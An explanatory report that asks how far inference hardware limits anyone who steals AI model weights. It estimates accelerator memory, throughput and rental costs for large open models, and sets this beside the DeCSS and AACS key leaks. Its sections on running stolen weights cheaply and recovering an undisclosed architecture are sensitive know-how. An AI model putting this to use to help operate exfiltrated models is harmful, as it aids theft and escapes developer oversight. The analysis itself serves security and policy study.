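# Inference hardware as a limit on the use of stolen AI model weights

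## What a thief of model weights still lacks

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires during training. Large models have billions or trillions of them, which developers store as ordinary files. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files for their best models secret and sell access to the running models. A thief who copies the files gets the result of the whole training effort, but has to load them onto machines with enough memory and speed to get answers from the model. For the largest models, that means specialised servers that few people own. The hardware barrier is the cost and difficulty of getting such machines, and it affects how many people could use a stolen model and how soon.

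Many digital secrets have no such barrier. For example, film studios encrypted DVDs with a scheme called the Content Scrambling System (CSS). In October 1999 the Norwegian programmer Jon Lech Johansen and two people who remain anonymous released DeCSS, a short Windows program that removed the encryption. *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement* (Touretzky, 2001), a statement for the defence in a lawsuit over such programs, explained that the key to each film file was only 5 bytes long. The disc carried that key in encrypted form, and DeCSS recovered it with a master key from one company's software player. Later programs didn't need the master key, because a design flaw let a PC of 2001 work out a film's key in under a minute. Keith Winstein and Marc Horowitz wrote a decryption program in seven lines of code (later six) and used it to play part of *The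 Matrix* for an audience at MIT. Charles Hannum then wrote a 442-byte version. According to Smith's *Tiny C code bests seven-line DVD decoder*, Hannum claimed that it could descramble more than 21.5 megabytes a second, which is faster than DVD playback requires.

The later scheme for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, AACS, failed in a similar way. In February 2007 a forum user found one of its keys, 16 bytes long, by searching the memory of a computer that was playing a disc. When the licensing body sent letters telling websites to remove the key, readers posted it more widely, and in the first week of May a Google search found it on almost 700,000 pages. Using the key also required a disc, a drive and a decryption program, but film fans already owned discs and drives, and the program was a free download.

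Model weights are far larger than the AACS key. RAND (2024), a research organisation that studied how developers might protect weights, assumed that those of frontier models (the most capable at the time) take up terabytes. Developers of secret models rarely publish their size, so the best guide is open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, nearly a hundred billion times the size of the AACS key. Smaller models still take up hundreds of gigabytes. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, lists 285 billion parameters for its V4 Flash, which would fill 285 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

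The size of the weights makes the theft slower and easier to notice. Storing them afterwards would not be much trouble, since a drive that holds 1.56 terabytes is easy to buy, but using them is harder.

### From weights to words

Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; RAND estimates about four tokens for every three English words. To produce one token, the machine converts the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through the model's layers, multiplying them by each layer's weights. It then scores every token in the model's vocabulary, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and starts again. A 750-word answer takes about a thousand of these rounds. Moonshot AI's technical card for Kimi K3, for example, lists 93 layers and a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens.

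Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token. Most of its weights are in separate blocks called experts. For each token, a small routing step chooses 16 of 896 experts, which run along with 2 shared experts that are always used. The parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, total 104 billion, slightly under 4% of the model. DeepSeek's larger model, V4 Pro, uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion. This design greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the storage required, because the next token may need different experts and the machine must keep all of them readily accessible.

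In practice, "within reach" means in fast memory. K3's files average a little over half a byte per parameter, so the active parameters for one token take up roughly 58 gigabytes. A home computer reading them from a drive that delivers 5 gigabytes a second would need nearly 12 seconds for each token and more than three hours for that 750-word answer, or somewhat less if it kept the most frequently used weights in memory. With the right software, a stolen model might therefore run on an ordinary computer, but too slowly for most of what anyone would want it for, whereas Hannum's DVD program ran faster than the film.

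Accelerators remove this bottleneck. These chips, such as Nvidia's well-known H100, do AI arithmetic and carry their own very fast memory. A model of K3's size is too big for the memory of a single accelerator, so operators link several, commonly eight, inside one machine, called a server here. The technology site Notebookcheck suggests loading the full Kimi K3 on an Nvidia DGX B200, a server with 1,440 gigabytes of accelerator memory. That looks slightly too small, because the files total 1,560 gigabytes and a running model also needs working memory for the conversations it is handling. The published version would therefore need a second server unless someone compressed it further.

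### A copy, a way to run it, and enough machines

RAND names only two things a thief needs, besides the weights, to abuse a stolen model. One is computing power for inference, which RAND considered cheap at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the model's architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, without which the weight files are just a long list of numbers. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many engineers need to know, and any of them could memorise it and take it elsewhere. An attacker might also infer it from the way the weight files are organised.

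A thief who knows the architecture still needs serving software that fits the model. These programs spread a model over several accelerators and schedule incoming requests. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a recipe for the serving program vLLM, shows that one command can start a model when its developer cooperates. The command divides the weights eight ways, allows up to 512 requests to run at once, and sets about a dozen other options. Some are specific to DeepSeek's models, such as the setting for the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens and back. The command relies on a good deal of programming that other people have already done. A model that its owner never meant to release has no public recipe, so its thief would have to steal the company's serving code as well or write a replacement, and a clumsy replacement could waste much of the capacity of the thief's machines.

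Lacking the software to run the weights is a real obstacle for an amateur working alone, but one capable person can remove it for everybody, as the programmers who wrote DeCSS did. The weights and the software are both information, so once a single thief has both and posts them, anyone with the bandwidth can have them too. Accelerators can't be copied, so every user has to buy, rent, borrow or hijack them, and an accelerator that is busy with one person's work is not free for another's.

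The number of machines a thief needs depends on how the model will be used. Someone who wants to ask it a few hundred questions needs it to run for an afternoon, while a company that wants to sell it to millions of customers needs it to run for all of them at once, all day. Both have the same files, but a single figure for "the cost of using stolen weights" is unlikely to cover both uses.

### The first answer and all the later ones

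It helps to split the cost in two. Let F be the fixed cost of getting the first copy to run at all, which covers the smallest set of machines that can hold the model and the labour of setting it up. Let c be the cost of each further unit of work, say a million tokens, in machine time and electricity. Then n units of work cost

F + c × n

in total, or F/n + c apiece. For a thief with a small job, F is nearly the whole bill. For one with a very large job F hardly shows, and c decides everything. The formula is a simplification in two respects. Once the first set of machines is fully busy, more work requires a second set, so part of F comes back in steps. And a thief who rents pays by the hour, which turns most of F into something that depends on how long the job lasts.

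For a DVD key, both terms are close to zero, because F is a computer the user already owns and c is a little of that computer's time.

A thief of model weights must still pay for the computing needed to run the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in accelerator memory, warns that a competitor could serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost". This is fair relative to the cost of training, since one more customer adds very little. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, also describes the language-model business as having high upfront costs and comparatively low costs per extra customer, but thinks this could change. Developers have found that a model gives better answers if it does more computing on each question, typically by writing out a long chain of reasoning first. If the computing per question rises a hundredfold, the cost of an answer can rise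 by about as much, for a thief as well as for the owner. Ord concludes that a thief who ran the model on the scale of today's leading services would spend much more on inference than the original training had cost.

That last comparison assumes that training compute stays near the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. This was a reasonable guess in early 2025 but may not hold, and if training budgets keep growing, the thief's saving grows with them. The point about running costs doesn't depend on this assumption. Unlike a key, which either opens the disc or doesn't, the same weights can give better or worse results depending on how much computing their holder has available. DeepSeek's V4 offers this choice through one mode without deliberate reasoning and two with increasing amounts of it. Ord expects extra inference to help most on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and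 programming. A thief short of machines might therefore get weaker results than the developer on hard programming tasks, or wait much longer for them, even with identical files.

Prices for Kimi K3 are weak evidence about c. Willison noted that seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, and that most of them matched Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These hosts could simply download the weights, but they still charged for the service. Their prices include a profit margin of unknown size, which a thief wouldn't pay. A thief would also avoid any fees arising from Moonshot's licence, which requires larger hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with the company.

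### If the files are already out

RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly (Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024). Few thefts of weights are known, as Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The article covers letters in which the US congressman Ro Khanna asked five AI companies for data on every known attempt to get at their weights. Khanna warned that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that a theft by China could instantly erase the American lead in AI. In both warnings he assumes that the thief can run the model, but a large state and a small group differ greatly in their ability to do so.

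A theft also ends the developer's control over how people use the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes this point about openly published models, and it applies equally to stolen ones. Anthropic could detect and ban customers whose use of Claude might have supported work on biological weapons, because they were using Claude on a system that Anthropic oversees. When people run a model on their own hardware, its developer cannot monitor them, and they can remove its safeguards. After a key leaked, the film industry could at least protect new discs with a different one. An AI developer can train a new model and guard it better, but the stolen one will keep working as well as before.

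After a leak, hardware may be the main remaining limit on who uses the model. If that limit is strong, few could use the model at first, even if nobody can undo the leak. Those few would mostly be organisations that own accelerators or can pay for them, and everyone else would have some time to prepare. With a weak limit, the leak would look more like that week in May 2007.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends partly on how many accelerators one copy of a frontier model needs and how much work they can do in a day. It depends as much on what the thief plans to do, since running a public service could cost orders of magnitude more than a few hours of private use. It also depends on what the machines cost to buy or rent, who can get them, and whether cloud companies' customer checks stop any thieves. The barrier may be temporary, in which case it matters how long it lasts and whether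 thieves always overcome it. Earlier leaks and open releases offer some evidence about how quickly people find the hardware once they have the files.

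## How many accelerators one copy needs

A stolen model runs at full speed only if it fits in accelerator memory. The amount it needs is:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache + overhead

The weights usually take up most of the memory, and their size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Formats that use fewer bytes are less precise. Two bytes and one byte per parameter are both common, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro use half a byte (four bits) for most of their parameters.

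In practice, K3 and V4 Pro average about 0.56 bytes per parameter, slightly more than half a byte. Hyperstack, a company that rents out accelerators, calculated that K3's 2.8 trillion parameters should take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, but its files total 1.56 terabytes. One reason is that each block of parameters shares an extra number that sets its scale. According to a user's summary on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open models, part of K3 also stays in a two-byte format. For V4 Pro, vLLM lists 893 gigabytes (GB) of files for 1.6 trillion parameters.

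The KV cache holds lists of numbers, called keys and values, that the machine calculates for every token it reads or writes and uses again for each later token. Keeping them in memory avoids repeating the calculation, but the cache grows with the length of the conversation, and a machine that handles many conversations at once needs room for all their caches.

This can limit how long a conversation a server can handle. In one of Nvidia's recipes for running V4 Pro with vLLM, eight B200 accelerators can handle 1,048,576 tokens, but eight H200s, an older type with less memory, can handle only 86,016. vLLM's own recipe allows 800,000 tokens on eight H200s, so the lower figure isn't a fixed limit of the chips. The two recipes divide the model among the accelerators differently, which probably explains most of the gap. For the official release, which replaced the preview, Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*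 offers the full million tokens on every set-up it lists, with room in the cache for about three such conversations.

Newer designs also need less cache. V4 Pro needs a tenth as much as DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 for a conversation of a million tokens. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers keep a summary of fixed size, and only the other 24 have a cache that grows with the conversation. A thief who wants short answers to short questions can cap the conversation's length, which keeps the cache small.

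Overhead covers temporary results, the serving program's own needs and a safety margin. The vLLM settings for Moonshot AI's K3 limit the program to 95% of accelerator memory. The weights can take up more room in memory than on disk because some set-ups, such as vLLM's recipe for V4 Pro on H200s, keep a copy of certain parameters on every accelerator.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts every parameter, not only the active ones, as the rental company Spheron notes. Most of the experts are used within a short stretch of text. If K3 chose its 16 experts out of 896 at random for each token, it would use more than 80% of the experts in each layer within a hundred tokens. Its actual choices aren't random, but its training included a method for balancing work among the experts, so a thief probably can't save much by leaving some of them out.

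### A worked example

Mistral Large 4, a new model from the French company Mistral, has one trillion parameters, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms” any open-weight models* (2026). Gerke's *Large 4* reports that about 49 billion of them are active for each token and that Mistral plans to publish the weights from the end of October 2026.

At one byte per parameter, the weights would take about 1,000 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640 GB, which is too little. Eight H200s have 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB in total. If the serving program can use 95% of that, about 72 GB remains for the KV cache and everything else. The announced parameter count is a round number, and if the true count is 1.05 trillion, only about 22 GB remains. That might be enough for one user, but it would be tight for a busy service.

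At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 2,000 GB, and the thief would need two H200 servers or one server with eight B300s, a newer Nvidia accelerator with 288 GB. At K3's average of 0.56 bytes, the weights would take up 560 GB and just fit on the eight H100s. Someone who counted only the 49 billion active parameters would wrongly conclude that one H100 was enough, since those take up 49 GB at one byte each.

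Running one copy of a model takes far fewer accelerators than training it. Gerke reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 accelerators, several hundred times as many as one H200 server contains.

Published requirements for Mistral's previous large model show the same pattern. Its 675 billion parameters take up about 1,350 GB at two bytes per parameter, 675 GB at one byte and 340 GB at half a byte. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists several servers for the two-byte version and a single H200 or B200 server for the one-byte version. Mistral says that eight H100s, or eight of the older A100s, are enough for the half-byte version. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends the half-byte version mainly for conversations under 64,000 tokens and says to expect slightly worse results on images.

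### What the largest open models need

Northflank, a company that helps customers run models, says Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators for running K3 in production but hasn't published a minimum. Figures for the smallest set-ups therefore come mostly from people who write or test serving software. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X, which also have 288 GB each. It puts the minimum for B200s at 16, so the single B200 server suggested by Notebookcheck is too small. For Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists eight H200s.

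| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Size of weights | Smallest published set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 1,560 GB | 8 B300s or 8 MI355Xs; otherwise 16 B200s or 16 H200s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 865 GB (preview) or 893 GB | 8 H200s, 8 B200s, 8 B300s or 8 MI355Xs |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | at least 500 GB (calculated) | 8 H200s |
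| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion / 41 billion | about 340 or 675 GB (calculated) | 4 B200s or 8 H100s at half a byte; 8 H200s at one byte |

Some suppliers give higher minimums. Yotta Labs (2026) calls K3 unrealistic on any server with eight accelerators, but it assumes 192 GB per accelerator, and its conclusion doesn't hold for the B300. vLLM's developers write that K3 "can barely fit" on a B300 server, even though eight B300s have 2,304 GB, about 740 GB more than the weights need. They may be assuming many long conversations, since they also warn that limited cache space reduces the server's total output.

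Nvidia's recipe for Moonshot AI's model uses 16 GB300s, which are B300-generation accelerators paired with an Nvidia processor. For V4 Pro, Nvidia recommends 16 B200s rather than eight, although the larger set-up produces only 6% more tokens per accelerator. These recommendations are for operators who want to serve many users efficiently, so a thief working alone could use the minimum number of accelerators instead.

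A model that needs two servers also needs a fast connection between them. Serving software can split each layer across all the accelerators, but they then have to combine their partial results before they can continue. At two exchanges per layer, each pass through K3's 93 layers requires 186 exchanges. Software can also put different layers on different servers, which greatly reduces the traffic between them. Lambda, a cloud company, combines these methods for K3. It puts half the layers on each of two servers and splits each layer across the eight accelerators within a server. Even so, it lists a specialised network such as InfiniBand as a requirement, so two servers in different buildings would work poorly.

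### Closed models

Outsiders can only estimate the size of the leading closed models, and test scores offer some guidance. In tests reported by Moonshot AI, K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3 trailed Fable 5 on a set of very difficult academic questions, with 43.5 against 53.3.

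A model of about three trillion parameters can therefore come close to good closed models on some tasks. This is weak evidence about the size of those models, because better training data could make a smaller model equally capable, and a closed model could also be several times larger than K3.

The table below shows how many eight-accelerator servers would hold the weights of models with illustrative sizes from one to ten trillion parameters, if programs could use 95% of the memory. The counts include no specific allowance for the KV cache, so a model that only just fits might need another server in practice.

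| Parameters | 0.56 bytes each | 1 byte each | 2 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 560 GB: 1 H200 server or 1 B300 server | 1,000 GB: 1 H200 or 1 B300 | 2,000 GB: 2 H200 or 1 B300 |
| 3 trillion | 1,680 GB: 2 H200 or 1 B300 | 3,000 GB: 3 H200 or 2 B300 | 6,000 GB: 6 H200 or 3 B300 |
| 10 trillion | 5,600 GB: 6 H200 or 3 B300 | 10,000 GB: 10 H200 or 5 B300 | 20,000 GB: 19 H200 or 10 B300 |

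The same method correctly gives one B300 server or two H200 servers for K3 and one H200 server for V4 Pro, the two largest open models. For closed models, it gives between 8 and 152 accelerators. The format of the weights matters nearly as much as the number of parameters, and thieves can convert the weights to a smaller format after stealing them. Conversion reduces the number of accelerators less if the owner already uses four bits, as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek do.

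### When fast memory runs short

A thief without enough accelerators can keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and larger but slower. Chan's *Kimi K2.6 for Local AI in 2026* gives approximate speeds for a 340 GB version of K2.6, compressed to about two bits per parameter. A computer with 384 GB of ordinary memory and no accelerator produces about 10 tokens a second. One with four RTX 3090 gaming cards and 256 GB of ordinary memory produces about 7.

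These are round numbers from a website about running AI at home, so they need checking. K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, or about 11 GB in the compressed version. Ten tokens a second would mean reading about 110 GB a second, which is plausible for modern computer memory. The machine with gaming cards could be slower despite having them because they hold less than 100 GB in total. Most of the weights would still be in ordinary memory, which an older computer might read more slowly.

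Ordinary memory is a serious option for a thief who has a small job and can wait, at least for a model of K2.6's size. At 10 tokens a second, a 750-word answer takes less than two minutes. Someone with 300 questions could get all the answers in about eight hours if the model didn't write long chains of reasoning first. For comparison, vLLM's developers measured 118 tokens a second for a single user of K3, a much larger model, on 16 GB300s, before they applied a technique that roughly tripled the speed.

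Larger models are harder to run. K3 needs about 58 GB of weights for each token, so a computer that reads 110 GB a second would produce at most two tokens a second, and it would need more than 1,560 GB of memory. At that speed, the 300 answers would take about 42 hours. If the computer read the weights from a fast drive instead, each token would take nearly 12 seconds and the answers would take about six weeks. A commenter on Hugging Face wondered about keeping a compressed K3 in 1,000 GB of ordinary memory and the most-used experts on one or two accelerators. That could help if some experts are used much more than others, but K3's balanced design limits the benefit.

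Several desktop computers could instead share the work, each holding some of the layers and passing on only a small amount of data for each token. K3 represents a token as a list of 7,168 numbers, and its design also requires up to eight saved lists from earlier layers. At two bytes per number, this comes to about 130 kilobytes, which an ordinary office network can carry in about a millisecond.

The machines have to take turns, because each one needs the previous one's results. Holding K3 would take at least 13 desktops with 128 GB of memory each. If each read its memory at 110 GB a second, together they would produce only about two tokens a second for one conversation. Extra machines would provide the necessary memory and could work on several conversations at once, but they wouldn't make any one answer come faster. Slicing every layer across the machines would let them work on the same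 token together, but each token would then require those 186 exchanges. If each exchange took a millisecond on an office network, the delays alone would limit the speed to about five tokens a second.

### Knowing what to do with the weights

Thieves also need to know which calculations to perform, whatever machines they use. A weight file contains tensors, which are blocks of numbers, along with their sizes and usually their names. K3's files would show that the model has 93 layers and 896 experts, and how many numbers represent each token. Some files also contain notes on the architecture, and developers often keep the remaining settings in a short configuration file beside the weights.

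Without that configuration file, some choices are harder to recover. The number of experts that K3 uses for each token doesn't affect the size of any tensor, and the activation function, a simple formula applied between multiplications, has no weights of its own. A thief could try different options and check how well the model predicts ordinary text, since a wrong choice should usually make the predictions worse.

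Participants in an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, disagree about how much of the architecture someone could work out by trial and error. One thinks that testing standard activation functions wouldn't take long if the model used the same one in every layer, and suspects that even a wrong choice might work, because language models tolerate a surprising amount of damage. But trying every combination for the whole architecture would be hopeless because a frontier model has too many tensors.

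Another participant estimates that the task could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the model contains. The participant cites Gemma, Google's family of open models, which took a fair amount of work to get running properly even though people had a paper describing it and a faulty program to start from.

These are informal guesses, but K3's design gives some support to the more pessimistic participant's view. K3 has its own activation function, so testing the standard ones wouldn't find it. Most of its layers use an unusual form of attention, and another new component lets each layer use the outputs of earlier blocks of layers. Someone with only the tensors would see some unfamiliar names and sizes and have to work out the formulas behind them. Moonshot AI published its formulas, but a closed developer might keep similar inventions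 secret.

The upper end of that estimate still seems far too high for a real theft. Two participants expect anyone who can steal the weights to get at least part of the code as well, and one of them thinks the architecture would then be fairly easy to work out. This fits RAND's view that the architecture is harder to protect than the weights. The computers that run a model for customers need both the weights and the code that uses them, so an intruder on those machines might well find both.

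Running a model requires working software as well as knowledge of its architecture. vLLM's developers had K3's architecture and previewed their work a week before the weights came out, but they had to redesign how their program reuses the cache because K3 combines two kinds of memory that need different treatment. They also wrote one program to arrange the user's messages in the exact sequence of tokens K3 requires and another to separate the model's reasoning from its answer. At release, users could run the result only from a ready-made package because it depended on so many unfinished components.

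Much of this work makes K3 faster or lets it serve more people, so a thief with a few questions could use simpler, slower code. But that code must still do the calculations and format the messages correctly, or the answers may be poor for reasons that are hard to find. A capable engineer with the stolen code could probably solve these problems in days or weeks, while an amateur with only the weight files might never solve them.

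Public software also makes later thefts easier to exploit. The vLLM developers say that their new cache system works for other models with a similar mixture of layers. If a closed model uses ideas that have appeared in open ones, a thief can reuse much of the public code to run it. A model would be hardest to run if it had several secret inventions and was stolen without any of its software.

Even with complete setup instructions, starting a large model takes hours. Nvidia's instructions for running V4 Pro with vLLM allow one and a half to three hours to download 865 GB of weights, then up to 90 minutes for the first launch. A thief who rents accelerators by the hour could pay for most of that time before getting an answer from the model.

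## How much work one installation can do

A stolen model's output depends on how fast the hardware can process a prompt (prefill) and generate the answer (decode). Prefill is much faster. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026), for example, a single AMD MI300X accelerator running a small model of 8 billion parameters processed new prompts at 10,000 to 13,000 tokens a second but generated only 20 to 190 tokens a second for each request.

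### Reading the prompt

The machine has the whole prompt from the start, so it can pass thousands of tokens through each layer together. It fetches the layer's weights from memory once and uses them for all those tokens, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it can process the prompt. Each token takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per active parameter. Mistral Large 4, the trillion-parameter example above, has 49 billion active parameters, so it needs about 98 billion operations per token. Nvidia rates eight H200s at about 16 quadrillion operations a second on one-byte numbers, so they could process at most about 160,000 prompt tokens a second.

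Real systems reach a fraction of this ceiling. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system, built on the serving program SGLang, that read 52,300 tokens a second per server of eight H100s, which do arithmetic as fast as H200s. DeepSeek's model had 37 billion active parameters, so this was about a quarter of the ceiling. At the same fraction, the example model would read about 40,000 tokens a second, or a 7,500-word prompt in a quarter of a second.

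Ordinary processors do far less arithmetic. Assuming one manages 5 trillion useful operations a second, it would read about 50 tokens a second. That is fast enough for a short question, but programs that write software send much longer prompts. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites a median of 68,000 tokens for GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which the processor would take 23 minutes to read.

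In a continuing conversation, the KV cache eliminates most of this work. For a conversation of 21,600 tokens, the MI300X took about 2 seconds to start without the cache and 0.15 seconds with it.

### Writing the answer

The machine writes an answer one token at a time and has to fetch all the active parameters from memory for each token. With a single user, it spends much longer fetching them than doing arithmetic. This gives a simple upper limit:

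tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. An H200 delivers 4,800 GB a second, so eight deliver 38,400 GB. At one byte per parameter, the example model's active parameters take up 49 GB, and bandwidth limits output to about 780 tokens a second. At 0.56 bytes per parameter, the limit is about 1,400.

A computer that reads ordinary memory at 110 GB a second, the speed used earlier, could generate at most 2.2 tokens a second at one byte per parameter, or 4 at 0.56 bytes. A server processor with twelve memory channels can read about 460 GB a second, which raises these limits to about 9 and 17 tokens a second.

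A small model on one accelerator can get fairly close to its limit. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026), a model of 1.5 billion parameters on an RTX 3090 gaming card reached 63% of its limit. Large models on several accelerators do much worse. In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), two servers, each holding half the layers, generated 38 or 39 tokens a second for a single user. That is 5% of the limit for eight accelerators at one byte per parameter, and 3% at 0.56 bytes. The second server doesn't raise the limit because the two take turns. The measurements are a good check on the example because V4 Pro also has 49 billion active parameters, and the accelerator, a version of Nvidia's H20, has the same memory and bandwidth as an H200 but far less arithmetic power. Kimi K3's 118 tokens a second on 16 GB300s was also about 5% of its limit.

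At 39 tokens a second, each token takes about 26 milliseconds, although fetching the weights should take little more than one millisecond. Most of the delay probably comes from the many small steps in each layer, where the accelerators have to start each calculation, exchange partial results and wait for the slowest among them. Faster memory hardly shortens these delays. The machine also has to read the KV cache for each token, but this explains little of the delay, since the time per token was almost the same at 8,000 tokens of context as at a million.

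Speculative decoding recovers much of the lost speed. A small helper model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little more time than generating one token. The limit above then applies to the number of passes rather than the number of tokens. With up to seven predicted tokens at a time, LMSYS reached 150 to 174 tokens a second on the two servers and up to 271 on a single server. A B300 server reached 384, only 1.4 times the 271, although each B300 has about 46 times the H20's peak arithmetic speed. A thief who wants these speeds would have to steal or train a helper model that predicts the stolen model's output well.

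### Sharing the weights among many requests

Most of the machine's arithmetic capacity sits idle when it writes for one user. Batching puts it to use, because the machine can fetch a layer's weights once and apply them to the next token of every waiting request. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) works this out for the simplest case, a model on one accelerator that uses all its parameters for every token. Each round of writing, which adds one token to every request, takes the longer of two times:

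fetching time = bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × number of requests ÷ operations per second

As long as fetching the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, an extra request adds almost nothing to the total time, so the chip time per token falls in inverse proportion to the number of requests. For an H200 at one byte per parameter, the two times are equal at about 200 requests. Beyond that, adding requests slows each one down without reducing the chip time per token.

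Mixture-of-experts models need many more simultaneous requests to get the full benefit of batching, because different requests use different experts. Suppose the example model chose its experts at random, in the same proportion as K3 (16 out of 896). A single request would fetch 49 GB of weights per token. With 32 requests, the machine would use about 44% of the experts in each round and fetch about 456 GB, or 14 GB per token. A model that used the same 49 GB for every request would fetch only 1.5 GB per token. With 512 requests, the example model would use nearly all its experts but fetch only about 2 GB per token. Arithmetic would become the limit only at about 4,200 requests.

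Eight H200s couldn't hold 4,200 conversations at once, because the 72 GB left beside the example model's weights would give each one only 17 MB. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) says that, for large mixture-of-experts models in general, a single server may not have room for enough users to make the service profitable. Companies therefore spread the experts over many servers. Each accelerator then holds fewer experts, which leaves more memory for conversations, and each expert handles tokens from all the servers' users.

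Memory can matter more than arithmetic speed when a service has many users. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, by the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reports that DeepSeek's R1 produced 982 tokens a second per H200 when each user got 50 tokens a second. The figure for H100s, in the firm's *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, is 74. Both chips have the same arithmetic speed, but R1's 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, don't fit in the 640 GB of one H100 server. The tests used different software and set-ups, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

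Long conversations also reduce the number of requests an accelerator can handle at once. One of LMSYS's set-ups handled 32 requests per accelerator when each had 4,000 tokens of context, but only two at a million tokens, and its output per accelerator fell from 760 tokens a second to 107. Moving caches to ordinary memory makes room for more users, but SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found that H200s became unreasonably slow when they served large numbers of users this way. With only a few users, H200s offered about as much performance per dollar as newer chips.

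### What a small job costs per token

LMSYS's measurements on 16 H20s show how the economics change as requests are added. The table gives only the cost of writing responses, because separate servers read the prompts. It assumes a rent of $2 per accelerator-hour, the rate DeepSeek used in the accounts described below.

| Requests per accelerator | Tokens per second per accelerator | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens written |
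|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 77 | $7.23 |
| 4 | 237 | 59 | $2.35 |
| 8 | 397 | 50 | $1.40 |
| 16 | 584 | 37 | $0.95 |
| 32 | 760 | 24 | $0.73 |

Even the first row describes 16 simultaneous users. A thief working alone with one eight-accelerator server would get about 213 tokens a second at the same conversation length. At $16 an hour for the server, that is about $21 per million tokens, nearly 30 times the cost in the last row.

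The thief would pay that rate only if the server were busy all the time. The earlier job of 300 answers, about 300,000 tokens, would take less than 25 minutes with the answers written one after another, but the thief also pays rent during the download and first launch. A five-hour rental would cost $80, or $267 per million tokens. A developer with a full service would pay about 1/365 as much per token. But $80 is a small sum, so the higher rate would hardly discourage a thief who needs only 300 answers.

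Legitimate users face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) followed one developer who used Anthropic's Claude through its paid service for four weeks, then an open model on the company's own accelerators for another four. The company's share of its hardware cost $2.83 per million tokens, while the paid service cost $0.57, largely because the service discounted cached tokens, which made up 99% of the input. Total costs, including labour, were 40% lower with the company's own hardware when the developer shared it with others, but 44% higher when it was reserved for that developer alone. This is a single case with two different models, but it fits the theory that idle accelerators make small installations expensive.

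A thief's software might also use the hardware less efficiently. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip Comparison* reports about 52 simultaneous requests on H200s at 26 tokens a second each, or about 1,350 tokens a second in total. SemiAnalysis doesn't give the number of accelerators, but the figures are consistent with eight. LMSYS generated about 6,080 tokens a second per server at a similar speed for each user, on accelerators with less arithmetic power. Part of the difference is that SemiAnalysis's machines apparently also processed the prompts. Much of the rest is probably because LMSYS used speculative decoding, spread the experts over two servers and tuned the software for this one model.

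### DeepSeek's account of one day

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for a service with millions of requests, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. The figures cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Chinese time. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, each with 37 billion active parameters, ran on an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100. The models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56% of them from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Users received 20 to 22 tokens a second.

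DeepSeek's *open infra index* gives average rates of 73,700 tokens a second for a server processing input and 14,800 for one generating output. Dividing the day's token totals by those rates gives about 95 servers for input and 131 for output, which add up to the reported average number of servers. Each output server would have handled about 700 answers at once.

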